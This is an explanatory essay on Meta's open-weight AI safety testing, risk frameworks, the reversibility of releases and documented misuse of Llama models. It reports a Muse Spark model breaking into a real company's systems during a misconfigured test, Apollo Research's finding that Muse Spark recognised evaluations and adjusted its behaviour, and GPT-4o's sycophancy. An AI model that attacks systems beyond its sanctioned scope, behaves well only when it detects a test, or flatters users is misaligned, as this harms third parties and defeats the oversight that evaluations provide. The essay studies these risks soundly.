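Meta can do little to stop people from misusing a model once they have its weights, so most of its influence over misuse comes when it decides whether to publish them. Some of its published tests measure how often a model gives harmful answers when asked. Others measure what the model can do, or how much it helps a person who wants to cause harm. Tests of ability matter more for an open-weight model, because users can train away its refusals much more easily than they can add expertise it lacks.

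### Llama 2's red team

Before releasing Llama 2, Meta had more than 350 people try to provoke harmful answers from the chat version. They included employees, contractors and specialists in fields such as cybersecurity, election fraud and civil rights. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the number of successful prompts each tester found per hour fell from 1.8 to 0.45 over several rounds of testing and retraining. On average, 90% of the prompts that had worked on one version failed on the next.

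Meta also put about 2,000 hostile prompts to Llama 2-Chat and several rival models, and had people judge the answers. Llama 2-Chat gave harmful answers about as often as ChatGPT or less often, though Meta warned that the result depended on its choice of prompts and its guidelines for judging the answers. All the models did worse in long conversations than on single requests.

The testers also asked the model for help with nuclear, biological, chemical and cyber weapons. Meta called what they found "marginal" and gave no figures. That was probably fair for a model well behind GPT-4, but outsiders had to rely on Meta's account.

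### The two uplift studies on Llama 3

For the Llama 3 models of July 2024, Meta ran two experiments on uplift, which is how much better people do a harmful task with a model than with the tools they already have.

The cyberattack experiment used 62 volunteers from inside Meta, 31 of them experts in offensive security and 31 novices. Each volunteer first attempted a simulated attack with only the internet for help, then a different attack of similar difficulty with both the internet and the 405-billion-parameter model. Meta compared how many phases of the attacks they completed and found no significant improvement for either group.

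A result can fail to be significant because the model doesn't help or because the sample is too small to show that it does. Suppose a novice's score typically varies by 30 percentage points between two such challenges for reasons unrelated to the model. The average change across 31 novices would then have a standard error of 30/√31, or 5.4 points, so a gain would have to be about 11 points to be significant. If the model raised scores by 10 points, an experiment of this size would miss it more than half the time. The study is therefore decent evidence against a large benefit but weak evidence against a modest one.

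The experiment also had no separate control group. Everyone used the model on their second attempt, after some practice. Practice should have made the model look more helpful than it was, which makes the null result slightly more convincing. But tiredness or a harder second challenge could have hidden a real benefit.

The study of chemical and biological weapons had a better design. Teams of two had six hours to write a plan for a fictitious attack, from obtaining the agent to delivering it. Some teams had no formal training and others had a moderate amount. The control teams had only the internet, while the others also had Llama 3, connected to web search, software for running calculations and a library of hundreds of relevant scientific papers. Experts in biology, chemistry and operational planning then scored the plans for accuracy, detail, chance of escaping detection and likelihood of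 success. Meta found no significant difference between the scores of teams with and without Llama 3, either overall or for any model size or type of weapon.

Meta said a preliminary study had shown that its sample was large enough, but it did not publish the number of teams, so outsiders can't work out how large a benefit the study could have missed. The participants only wrote plans, so the study did not test whether an attacker with a laboratory and several months could use the model to find out why an experiment failed. It also did not include highly skilled people. Meta's conclusion that releasing Llama 3 carried a low risk of making such attacks more likely was reasonable for amateurs in 2024, but it can't be carried over to stronger models.

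Meta's automated tests gave similar results. Meta had the 70- and 405-billion-parameter models attempt a ransomware attack on a vulnerable computer without human help. Both could map the network, but the smaller model failed to break in on all 20 of its attempts, and the larger on all 23. Even 23 failures don't show that a model can't break in, since one with a 12% chance of success per attempt would fail all 23 about one time in twenty.

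In a phishing test, the 70-billion-parameter model deceived its victim in 24% of attempts, and the much larger model in only 14%. But the victim and the judge were both copies of the 70-billion-parameter model, so the results may be a poor guide to how people would respond. In another test, the larger model complied more often with requests to run malicious code, 10.4% of the time against 3.8% for the smaller one.

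### The Frontier AI Framework of February 2025

In May 2024 Meta signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, in which AI companies promised to define the risks they would not accept. In February 2025 its Frontier AI Framework (Meta, 2025) defined those risks for cyberattacks and for chemical and biological weapons. For each, the framework described "threat scenarios", such as a model breaking into a fully patched corporate network from start to finish, and sorted models into levels by how much they would help to bring about a scenario. Meta rewrote the levels in April 2026.

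| Risk level | February 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | The model would "uniquely enable" a threat scenario and no safeguard can prevent this. Stop development. | Further development could substantially contribute to a scenario, or deployment could uniquely enable one despite safeguards. Develop only with sufficient safeguards. |
| High | The model gives significant uplift but does not enable a whole scenario. Do not release. | Deployment could substantially contribute to a scenario. Deploy only with sufficient safeguards. |
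| Moderate | No significant uplift. Release. | No substantial contribution. Deploy. |

The 2025 version set no stricter limit for publishing weights than for hosting a model. Meta wrote that it intended to keep releasing models openly, partly because outsiders could then assess them independently. It also wrote that its tests would account for how it planned to release a model. But the safeguards it gave as examples, such as filtering misuse and blocking users by location, were better suited to a hosted model.

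The Center for AI Policy's *Meta's Frontier AI Framework* welcomed Meta's admission that some models might be too dangerous to release. It also found the phrase "uniquely enable" ambiguous, because it was unclear whether Meta's model would count if a rival's model, or a small group of human experts, could do the same damage. The Center also objected that Meta had considered only deliberate misuse, at a time when companies were starting to build agents that act on their own.

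A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Meta Frontier AI Framework*, made the related objection that Meta could publish a dangerous model if an equally dangerous one was already available, because the company measured uplift against what people could already do with textbooks, the internet and existing AI models. The post also argued that Meta could easily avoid ever having to stop development by planning a narrower deployment or pointing to heavy safeguards that would make the model much less useful.

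Llama 4 came out two months later. In its model card, Meta wrote that the models did not plausibly enable catastrophic cyberattacks, and that it had used expert-designed tests for chemical and biological weapons. It gave no scores or sample sizes for either. Meta did report that refusals on debated political and social topics had fallen from 7% with Llama 3.3 to below 2%. Meta thus published less safety evidence for Llama 4 than for Llama 3, although it now had a formal framework.

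### The revision of April 2026

The day before it launched Muse Spark, Meta replaced the framework with its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*. According to the change log, "Stop" became "Develop with Mitigations" and "Do not release" became "Deploy with mitigations". This is less of a retreat than it looks, because the old version also let Meta proceed once it had reduced the risk to moderate. The new wording mostly makes that explicit, though it also drops a clear default of not releasing.

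In other respects Meta tightened the rules. A model now reaches the high level if it could "substantially contribute" to a threat scenario, a much lower bar than uniquely enabling one. Meta added loss of control as a risk category. It also began to assess several dangers relative to a world without advanced AI, which partly closes the loophole that the forum post identified. But its definition of an uplift study still gives the control group access to existing AI models. Meta does not seem to have answered its critics directly, but these changes address much of their criticism.

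The rules for open weights improved most. When Meta plans to publish a model, it now assumes that attackers will train it further. It commits to training the model in dangerous skills itself before release, to find the most that attackers could achieve. This is the right test for a downloadable model, and the 2025 version of the rules only implied it.

Some of the new thresholds are numerical. In cybersecurity, Meta gives a model ten attempts at each of a set of simple hacking challenges. If the model solves at least 75% of them in any category, Meta provisionally rates it high and runs harder tests. This threshold is cautious because a model that succeeds in only 13% of its attempts at a challenge has a 75% chance of solving it at least once in ten.

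The thresholds for safeguards are looser. For example, Meta would require a model to refuse or safely answer at least 80% of the questions in BioTIER, a test about biological weapons, and at least 40% when the questioner uses known tricks to get around refusals. Meta said it might demand more of a more capable model. But even a perfect score would reveal little about how a model Meta planned to publish would behave after fine-tuning.

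Under the framework, Wang and Meta's director of alignment and risk have the power to approve a release. Wang's division builds the models, and he supervises the director.

Small models may fall outside the framework, which covers models trained with at least 10²⁶ arithmetic operations or likely to be unusually capable in one of the dangerous areas. By the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token, Muse Glimmer, which has 30 billion parameters, would need more than 550 trillion tokens of training text to reach the compute threshold. Meta nevertheless reported results for Glimmer on safety, chemistry and biology benchmarks, according to NVIDIA's *Muse Glimmer*.

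### Tests of the hosted Muse Spark

Meta promised to publish a safety report with each frontier release, open or closed. Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) describes testing Muse Spark with and without its protections, using thousands of scenarios designed to find weaknesses. Meta also trained the model on the reasons behind its safety rules, hoping it would better handle situations the rules did not cover. Fortune reported that the model refused 98% of requests on one bioweapons benchmark.

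Meta also said that it monitored live traffic because no evaluation is exhaustive. It can do this only with a model it hosts. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report* (2026), dated 20 days after the launch, concluded that the safeguards had reduced catastrophic risks to acceptable levels "for release in Meta AI", the company's own assistant.

Two outside organisations also tested Muse Spark. Irregular, a security testing company, gave it individual hacking tasks and longer simulated operations. Irregular's *Assessing Meta’s Muse Spark Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that it has solid basic knowledge. Apollo Research, which looks for deceptive behaviour in AI systems, reported that Muse Spark recognised tests more often than any other model Apollo had observed. It frequently identified a scenario as an "alignment trap" and reasoned that it should therefore behave honestly.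 If a model behaves well because it has noticed the test, its score is poor evidence of how it will behave in use. This problem affects tests of honesty and obedience more than tests of ability, unless the model also hides what it can do.

### The break-in of August 2026

On 5 August 2026 Meta confirmed that one of its models had hacked into another company during a cybersecurity test. According to the statement reproduced in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (Willison, 2026), Irregular had misconfigured the test and accidentally given the model internet access. The model then "exploited a security vulnerability" in the other company's systems.

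Meta's statement identified the model only as Muse Spark. Unnamed sources in Mann's *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* said it was Muse Spark 1.1 and that it had also changed the company's internal systems. Meta had released that version on 9 July, and its *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* rated the model's remaining risk as "moderate or lower".

The break-in doesn't necessarily contradict that rating. Meta reserves the higher levels for attacks that could cause mass casualties or large financial losses, and nobody has reported anything close to that here. The model got online because of Irregular's mistake, so this was less alarming than the case at OpenAI, where an agent found its own way out, as Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) pointed out. But the mistake doesn't explain why the model attacked a real company. It had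 probably been told to break into computers and treated the company's as part of the exercise. In its framework, Meta had listed containment failures only as an emerging risk that it did not yet know how to measure.

Two days later, in a letter about the incidents, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) called such misconfigurations "unacceptable when the stakes are this high". The senator wanted federal standards for testing frontier models, containing them and disclosing incidents. Chan and Ortutay (2026), in *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk*, reported that Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute asked why Meta thought anyone could control far more capable models if companies could not control today's. Meta publicly attributed the incidents to a testing error, which answers the senator's complaint better than it answers Aguirre's.

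Meta has not published the weights of Muse Spark 1.1, but it has published those of its immediate successor as Muse Spark Open, which PyTorch identifies as version 1.2. Meta had launched version 1.2 on the day it confirmed the break-in. The two versions came out less than a month apart, so the open model can probably do much of what its predecessor did. Extra safety training may make it less likely to attack a real company by accident, but someone with the weights can connect it to the internet and tell it to attack one.

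### Muse Spark Open and the missing report

Meta gave Muse Spark Open extra safety training, then put the detailed test results in the model card and summarised them as "strong safeguards across risk categories measured". It had used almost the same words about the hosted Muse Spark in April.

Meta also said the model met the thresholds of its "Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework", the third name for its risk rules in 20 months. If Meta kept April's rules for open weights, it should have trained the model in dangerous skills and still found the risk acceptable. The results would be the most useful evidence Meta could publish about Muse Spark Open.

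Such evidence belongs in the full evaluation report, which Meta said in October would be "available soon". Seven weeks later, the report does not appear to have come out. The April framework called for a prompt update whenever a model moved from closed to open release. Meta's report on Muse Spark was also late, but Meta hosted that model and could have withdrawn it if outside readers had found a serious flaw.

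The review by independent directors that Zuckerberg promised in August may provide a check before release. The April framework had given the board only general oversight and left the decisions to Wang and the director of alignment and risk. Directors who don't build models have less reason to rush a release, although they will depend on Wang's staff for most of their information. Meta did not mention a board review when it announced Muse Spark Open.

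## Whether a released model can be corrected

If the missing report on Muse Spark Open describes a serious flaw, Meta can publish a safer version, but it cannot withdraw the copies people have already downloaded. Critics of open weights argue that this undermines iterative deployment, in which developers expect to make mistakes and then correct them.

### The argument from irreversibility

People on both sides accept most of the facts behind this argument. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani et al., 2024) lists developers' inability to revoke access or monitor use among the distinctive properties of open-weight models. Its co-authors included Joelle Pineau of Meta and Dawn Song, who later joined the company. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific assessment guided by more than 100 experts, adds that developers cannot guarantee that users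 will adopt an update. A developer may therefore never learn of a fault, and if it does, it cannot recall the faulty copies or make people install a fix. If one release is dangerous enough, more caution with later releases would come too late to prevent the harm.

Releasing weights therefore weakens correction more than the other two promises of iterative deployment. Learning from use is harder without logs, but still possible. Kapoor and colleagues noted that developers might arrange some monitoring with the companies that host their models. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) suggests that a developer also look for abuse on its own hosted service, because people are probably trying similar things with downloaded copies. Meta could do both, but it would learn little about a careful criminal with a private copy.

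How long society has to adapt depends less on who holds the weights, unless attackers get ahead of defenders. If that happens, a developer can suspend a hosted model for a few weeks to give, for example, software companies time to fix the flaws it can exploit, but it can't give them that time if it has published the weights.

### OpenAI's rollback of GPT-4o

In April 2025 an OpenAI update made GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, sycophantic. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

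OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company reversed the update. OpenAI began releasing it on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. By Sunday it had concluded that something was wrong, based on early use and complaints. Late that night it changed the system prompt, which reduced much of the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

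The fault came from training, where OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI believed that this reward and several other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, had together weakened the main reward signal that limited sycophancy.

OpenAI's tests before the launch had missed the problem. The automated tests gave good results but did not measure sycophancy, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers had reported that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI launched it anyway. Afterwards it decided to test for sycophancy before each launch and to let behaviour problems block a release, as other safety problems could.

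This is good evidence for iterative deployment with a hosted model. Real use revealed a fault that testing had missed, and OpenAI both repaired the model and changed how it would test later ones. It is weaker evidence that hosting prevents harm, because OpenAI had ignored a warning and exposed a huge number of people to the fault. OpenAI was also lucky that users noticed the flattery within days and that it could go back to an earlier version without the fault. A subtler problem present in every version would have taken much longer to find and fix.

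### The same fault in downloaded weights

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) contrasts this rollback with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that OpenAI released in August 2025 and could not have taken back. People were downloading it more than 3 million times a month, or about 100,000 times a day. If OpenAI had released the weights of the sycophantic GPT-4o, at that rate people would have downloaded them about 400,000 times between Friday and Tuesday.

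OpenAI could still have announced the fault and recommended a new system prompt, but each developer would have had to install it. Large hosting companies would probably have done so within days. A small company that had built a companionship app and moved on to other work might never have heard about the fault. Anyone who had fine-tuned the faulty version would have had to repeat the work on the older weights and test the result again. Some would have decided the work wasn't worth the money, and their users would have had no way of knowing.

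On the other hand, fewer people might have received the fault in the first place if OpenAI had published the model's weights. OpenAI moved ChatGPT's users to the new version in two days without announcing it. A developer that publishes weights can't force an update on anyone, whether it repairs a fault or introduces one. Developers who already had the older weights could have kept them, waited for the first complaints and skipped the update.

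Sycophancy is also a fault that most companies would want to remove, since it can harm their customers. If the fault is that a model helps people plan attacks, people who want that help have good reason to keep the old copy. Hosting matters much more for this kind of fault, because a developer that hosts the model can remove the ability even when users want to keep it.

### Substitutes for a recall

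Defenders of open weights answer that a developer can replace a faulty model even if it can't recall the old one. Meta addressed Llama 2's needless refusals in Llama 3, and the developers who had complained about them had good reason to switch. People who misuse models sometimes have a reason to switch too, because newer models are usually more capable, but they will do so only if the new model is at least as easy to misuse. Old models can also remain in circulation for years, as Galactica has. Releasing a better model therefore works fairly well for faults that annoy users but poorly for dangerous abilities.

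A second reply is that thousands of outsiders can find and fix faults the developer missed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* accepts that access to the weights makes this more likely but doesn't guarantee it. Kapoor and colleagues add that scientists can't repeat an experiment on a hosted model once its developer retires it. But people who already have a copy of a released model don't automatically receive the fixes. The safety report also warns that malicious users may study open-weight models to find weaknesses in similar closed ones. Outside research is a strong argument for publishing weights in general, but it mostly helps developers improve the next model.

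Websites such as Hugging Face can also delete files. After LLaMA leaked, deletions did not affect the torrents, but according to the report, such removals are a significant barrier to many casual abusers. They work best against derivative models made for a harmful purpose. For image generators used to make fake sexual pictures of real people, Kapoor and colleagues thought it generally infeasible to stop the general-purpose models from spreading, but feasible and justified to crack down on versions tailored to this abuse. The makers of such versions want an audience, so they have to post them where a website can find and delete them.

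Finally, defenders point out that hosting a model doesn't guarantee control, because someone may steal the weights. The report identified no publicly confirmed theft as of December 2025, but warned that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the most sophisticated attackers. People can also misuse a hosted model without stealing it. According to an update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), skilled attackers could get past models' safeguards about half the time when given ten attempts.

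These are good reasons for companies to improve their security but weak reasons to publish weights. A spy agency that stole a model would probably keep it secret, so most criminals still wouldn't have it. When a company discovers a new way around its safeguards, it can block that method and close the accounts of people who used it. But because models can be stolen, no developer can promise to keep one under its control forever.

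### Safeguards meant to survive a release

Outsiders have repeatedly and cheaply removed the safety training from released weights, so researchers have looked for safeguards that would last. The most promising is to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model from the start.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested this with knowledge related to biological threats. They searched the training data for documents containing at least two terms from a list of warning words. In the stricter version, they dropped all of these documents, about 8% of the main training data. In the milder version, they used a small language model to check the flagged documents in the last stage of training and kept those it classified as harmless. Filtering took less than 1% of the computation needed to train the main model. They then trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from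 scratch, some on the filtered data and some on the unfiltered data.

The filtered models did no better than chance when judging possible answers about biological threats one at a time, and their scores on unrelated subjects did not noticeably fall. They also resisted attempts to teach them the missing material through up to 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of text, while earlier safeguards had failed within a few hundred steps.

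A filtered model lacks the dangerous facts, but it can still use them if someone puts them in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues found that a second technique, which disrupts how the model processes such material, helped with this, but no defence they tested withstood every combination of attacks. Filtering also did not seem to prevent general tendencies such as toxic language, which require no specialist knowledge. The study used small models that had not been trained to hold a conversation, and it tested them on a fairly harmless stand-in for real weapons knowledge.

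Researchers disagree about how much it would cost an attacker to undo the safeguard. O'Brien and colleagues conceded that 300 million tokens is not much text, but argued that collecting good material would be the hard part. The harmless collection and tests they relied on had cost more than $200,000 to make. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, calculated that an attacker who already had suitable data could undo the safeguard with less than $100 of computation. Both can be right, in which case filtering protects best against people who lack the expertise to assemble the data and would do little to stop a government or a well-funded group.

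Maiwald and colleagues, several of whom worked at the UK AI Security Institute, also tested filtering on protein models, which learn from protein sequences much as language models learn from text. They removed viral proteins from the training data of models with up to 3 billion parameters. From the smallest model to the largest, the filtered models made only 36% of the usual improvement at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins, but 99% of the usual improvement for other proteins. The researchers could restore almost all of the lost ability with only about $80 of computation, even for the largest model.

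Two other studies from 2026 improved on filtering, using ordinary medical knowledge as a safe stand-in for dangerous knowledge. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens instead of whole documents. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, was only as good at medical text as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computation. Removing whole documents was equivalent to cutting the computation only about 30-fold. Undoing the token filter took 13 times as much further training as undoing a leading method for erasing knowledge after training.

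Rathi and Radford also tested a common worry, that a model can't be trained to refuse questions about a subject missing from its training data. They trained their models to refuse medical questions and answer others. The model trained with individual medical tokens filtered out refused medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing noticeably more of the others. The model trained with whole documents filtered out refused harmless questions nearly as often as medical ones.

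*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) combined filtering with active suppression. After every 50 ordinary training steps, one step made the model worse at predicting medical text. In a model with about a billion parameters, restoring the missing knowledge then took 20 times as much medical text as it did with filtering alone. But an attacker still needed only about 2.1 million tokens, or roughly 0.01% of the text used in the original training.

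None of these studies tested a language model close to the size of Muse Spark Open. Glarou and Jaggi found that their safeguard grew stronger with model size, but the evidence on larger models is mixed. Casper and colleagues cite a test in which filtering was ineffective for gpt-oss. They also consider it an open question whether filtering can work for hacking, because defending computers requires much of the same knowledge as attacking them. O'Brien and colleagues listed Meta among the companies that had mentioned filtering harmful material from their training data, but none had explained precisely what it removed or how well the filtering worked.

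Even a perfect filter would not make released weights correctable. A developer has to decide what to remove before training the model, so filtering can't help with a danger nobody recognised until after the release.

### Marginal risk

A developer that can't take a model back needs a good way to decide whether to publish it. Kapoor and colleagues proposed looking at marginal risk, the risk that an open-weight model adds to what people can already do with closed models and older tools such as web search. A model that explains how a disease spreads adds little risk if Wikipedia has the same information.

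They set out six steps for analysing a particular kind of misuse:

1. Identify the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources.
2. Estimate the risk that exists without open-weight models.
3. Describe the defences that already exist.
4. Look for evidence that open-weight models add to the risk.
5. Consider how easily people could defend against the added risk.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

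Kapoor and colleagues applied these steps to seven earlier studies of misuse and found six incomplete. Those six did not establish how much risk open-weight models had added, though their conclusions could still be right. The researchers also assessed two cases themselves. They rated the marginal risk low for finding flaws in software, because attackers already had automatic tools for this and defenders could use the new models too. They found it considerable for fake sexual images, because open-weight image generators had made them much easier to produce and had already led to harm.

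The first of these ratings is out of date because it described the models of early 2024. By August 2026, a Muse Spark model had broken into a real company during a test. The method is still useful because it shows which facts would have to change for the answer to change. Its creators acknowledged that it doesn't weigh risks against benefits and can't account for dangers nobody has thought of. The second limit is especially serious for a release that nobody can undo.

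Marginal risk is also misleading for a long series of releases, because each published model becomes part of the standard for judging the next. If ten releases in a row each raise the risk of some harm by 5%, together they raise it by 63%. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* makes the same point without figures. Defenders of Meta can argue that any mistake would be small because each release was only a small step beyond what people already had, but some of Meta's steps were large, such as the one from Llama 2 to the biggest Llama 3.1 model.

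### Official advice since 2024

On 30 July 2024, a week after Meta released Llama 3.1, the US Commerce Department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) published its advice on open weights. NTIA (2024) advised the government to watch for risks but not to restrict the weights of systems then available. NTIA's *Policy Approaches and Recommendations* considered three options: restricting weights, monitoring them while preparing to act, and accepting or promoting openness. It recommended the second, while keeping the option to restrict some kinds of models later. According to Nextgov's *NTIA advocates open AI model weights in report to White House* (2024), the agency wrote that "quantifying the marginal risks and benefits is extremely difficult" and recommended collecting better evidence first.

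If the monitoring NTIA recommends reveals that a published model is dangerous, the government can restrict the next one, but the first is already out. NTIA's approach makes more sense if closed models are well ahead of open-weight ones, because officials can then discover a dangerous ability in a closed model and have some time to act before anyone publishes a model that has it.

That period of warning is now fairly short. The November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report* estimated that the best open-weight models were less than a year behind the best closed ones. The full report in February 2026 repeated the estimate and concluded that developers should not publish weights without evaluating the risks, including what people could do after retraining the model. It also found "fundamental limitations" in how well anyone can safeguard or monitor an open-weight model. In August,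 *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* described managing these risks as "fundamentally challenging", though it cited the progress on filtering.

Tse and colleagues proposed more specific rules in November 2026. Their framework is a joint project of Concordia AI, an AI safety group, and Z.AI, the Chinese company behind the open-weight GLM models. Z.AI has a commercial interest in continuing to publish weights, yet the framework is stricter on open-weight models than on hosted ones. It treats a given ability as more dangerous in a model that people can download, and it bases the amount of testing on how an open-weight model compares with the best closed models. It requires only light checks for a model well behind them, but the most intensive testing and an outside audit for one that surpasses them.

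The framework also recommends releasing models in stages. Z.AI first gave GLM-5.3 to selected security partners for testing, then offered it more widely through an API, and published the weights last. Similarly, Meta hosted Muse Spark 1.2 for about ten weeks before publishing the weights. Until the weights are published, a developer can do everything OpenAI did with GPT-4o, including going back to an earlier version. Ten weeks would have been ample time to catch GPT-4o's sycophancy, which OpenAI took three days to recognise. The same period would be much less useful for finding out what people can do with a model by retraining it, since a hosted service doesn't normally let them try.

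## Misuse traced to Llama models

Meta cannot see what people do with downloaded copies of its models, so nearly everything known about their misuse comes from outsiders. Journalists and academics have found Llama used in sexual chatbots and Chinese military research. A security company has linked it to a Russian propaganda network, and OpenAI has linked it to a Chinese surveillance tool. Other researchers have counted thousands of exposed servers and altered models, though these counts include a lot of harmless use. The documented cases are more serious, but there are few of them.

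### Press investigations and published papers

In June 2023, four months after Meta released LLaMA, The Washington Post reported on Allie, a chatbot that ran on it. Allie played an 18-year-old woman in sexual conversations that sometimes included rape and abuse, according to Genetic Literacy Project's *Allie the chatbot lover*, which reprints part of the article. AI Incident Database's *Incident 578* lists the case as an alleged exploitation of LLaMA. Futurism noted that people were already using other models for the same purpose. Allie's users had chosen to take part in a fantasy, so whether the chatbot harmed anyone is debatable.

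Fortune later found that a site called Chub AI offered more than 500 sexual role-play scenarios with child characters, and that a growing number of other sites offered similar ones. Fortune interviewed 18 developers and founders and concluded that OpenAI had spurred the market for uncensored chatbots and that Llama had then accelerated it.

*Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) identified the models behind web applications from settings pages, users' discussions and network traffic, whereas reporters often depend on what a site's owners tell them. It found 52 applications that ran on uncensored open-weight models, meaning models without working safeguards. Of these, 37 offered sexual role-play. The most common model, used by 18 of the 52, was a 13-billion-parameter derivative of Llama 2.

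One of the applications, Muah.AI, had more than 14,000 active users and charged subscribers between $19.99 and $99.99 a month. It banned role-play about child sexual abuse and had begun to delete it, but some users disguised what they were doing. Muah.AI had renamed two uncensored models, one derived from the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 and the other from a Mistral model. Its more expensive subscriptions also included OpenAI's GPT-4. OpenAI could have cut off Muah.AI's access to GPT-4, but Meta and Mistral had no way to cut off access to their models.

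The best-known military case is ChatBIT. *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use* (Pomfret and Pang, 2024), a Reuters investigation, described a June 2024 paper by six researchers, some of them at institutes under the Chinese army's Academy of Military Science. The researchers built ChatBIT by fine-tuning a Llama model to gather intelligence and answer questions for military decision-makers, and hoped to use it later for strategic planning and command. They wrote that it outperformed some models that were about 90% as capable as GPT-4, but did not explain how they had measured this. Reuters could not confirm ChatBIT's capabilities, and the researchers did not say whether the military had put it into service.

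It isn't certain which model they used. A version of the story in The Japan Times (2024) named the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2. But Reuters dated the model to February 2023, when Meta released the first LLaMA, and The Decoder's *Chinese military adapts Meta's AI model despite licensing restrictions* calls it Llama-13B. Either would have been well behind the best models when Reuters published the story.

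Meta replied that any use of its models by the Chinese army was unauthorised. Joelle Pineau, then at Meta, doubted that ChatBIT was significant, because the researchers had trained it on only 100,000 military dialogues. She called this "a drop in the ocean" next to the trillions of tokens used to train most models. That comparison is misleading because the researchers started from a model that Meta had already trained on at least a trillion tokens. Stanford had needed only 52,000 examples to turn LLaMA into Alpaca. A small dataset can change how a model responds, though it probably can't add much military expertise.

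Reuters found two other Chinese papers. In one, researchers at a state aircraft manufacturer with ties to the military used Llama 2 to train strategies for jamming enemy electronics. The other described using Llama to process data for the police. Sunny Cheung of the Jamestown Foundation, an American research institute, called the ChatBIT paper the first substantial evidence that Chinese military experts were systematically trying to exploit open-weight models. RSIS, a research school in Singapore, cited the case as evidence that Meta's ban on military use is hard to enforce (RSIS, 2025).

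Reporters and academics can find a website that advertises for customers or a laboratory that publishes its work, but they are unlikely to find a secret military project or a fraudster who runs a model at home and has no website. A published paper is strong evidence of which model family somebody used, but weak evidence that the result works.

### Threat intelligence

*CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets* (2025), a report by the security company Recorded Future, describes a Russian network that had set up more than 300 fake websites that year. Most posed as local news outlets in countries such as France, Germany and the United States, and others as political parties or fact-checkers. Recorded Future thought John Mark Dougan, an American living in Moscow, very likely ran them with support from the GRU, Russian military intelligence. According to the US Treasury and The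 Washington Post, the GRU also paid for the servers on which Dougan ran language models.

Several pieces of evidence connect the network to Llama. At a round table in Moscow in January 2025, Dougan mentioned an "uncensored" version of Llama. In a French television interview, his screen showed a script that called Ollama, a program for running models on one's own computer. One fake news article still contained a message from the model giving its knowledge cutoff as January 2023. Recorded Future considered this date a rough match for an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model and named two popular uncensored derivatives as likely candidates. Dougan's statement is good evidence that the network used Llama, but the exact version is closer to an educated guess because models often report their cutoff dates incorrectly.

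The network used the model mainly to rewrite real news, which made the sites look genuine. Of 35 sites aimed at Americans, only six had published the network's own fabricated stories or attracted any mention on social media. The stories that spread widely relied on faked videos, forged documents and friendly influencers. Recorded Future also thought running an uncensored model locally was a handicap, because removing safeguards can make a model worse at following instructions. Some articles ended with the model's notes on how it had rewritten them.

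The network had probably used a hosted model before. Axios' *OpenAI says its tools were used in foreign influence campaigns* (2024) mentioned that a Russian fake news operation run by an American had reportedly used OpenAI's tools, a description that fits Dougan. The network's articles were clumsier when it ran Llama on its own servers, but no AI company could close its account.

The clearest case of surveillance appears in OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2025), which describes a group of ChatGPT accounts, probably in China, that OpenAI called Peer Review. The users wrote sales pitches for a tool that would search social media for planned protests about human rights in China and report them to the Chinese authorities. One of them also used ChatGPT to debug code for the tool, which most often specified the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 as the model for the analysis.

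OpenAI could not verify the sales pitch or tell whether anyone had ever run the tool. Meta did not confirm that Llama was involved, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Says AI-Powered Surveillance Tools Using ChatGPT “Seem to Originate from China”*. OpenAI competes with Meta, but it was also reporting misuse of its own product, so there is little reason to think it invented the connection. It learned about the Llama model only because the user needed help from ChatGPT. Ben Nimmo, an investigator at OpenAI, told Axios that such users "sometimes give us a glimpse" of what they do elsewhere.

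OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who asked ChatGPT to help plan a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused, but the user later returned with status reports to edit, which suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without it. According to these reports, the wider programme employed hundreds of people and ran models on its own computers, "especially Chinese ones". OpenAI did not mention Llama in its summary of this programme.

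### The documented cases compared

| Case | Model | Harm | Strength of the link to Llama | Would another model have served? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allie, 2023 | LLaMA, size not reported | Violent sexual role-play | Fairly strong: press investigation | Yes, though probably less well in early 2023 |
| Muah.AI, reported 2025 | Derivative of Llama 3 8B | Sexual role-play, some of it about children | Fairly strong: researchers identified the model from users' discussions | Yes: it also used a Mistral derivative |
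| ChatBIT, 2024 | LLaMA or Llama 2, 13B | Possible military intelligence work; no evidence of use | Strong: the developers' own paper | Probably: China had its own open-weight models |
| Electronic warfare research, reported 2024 | Llama 2 | Possible military use | Strong: the developers' own paper | Probably |
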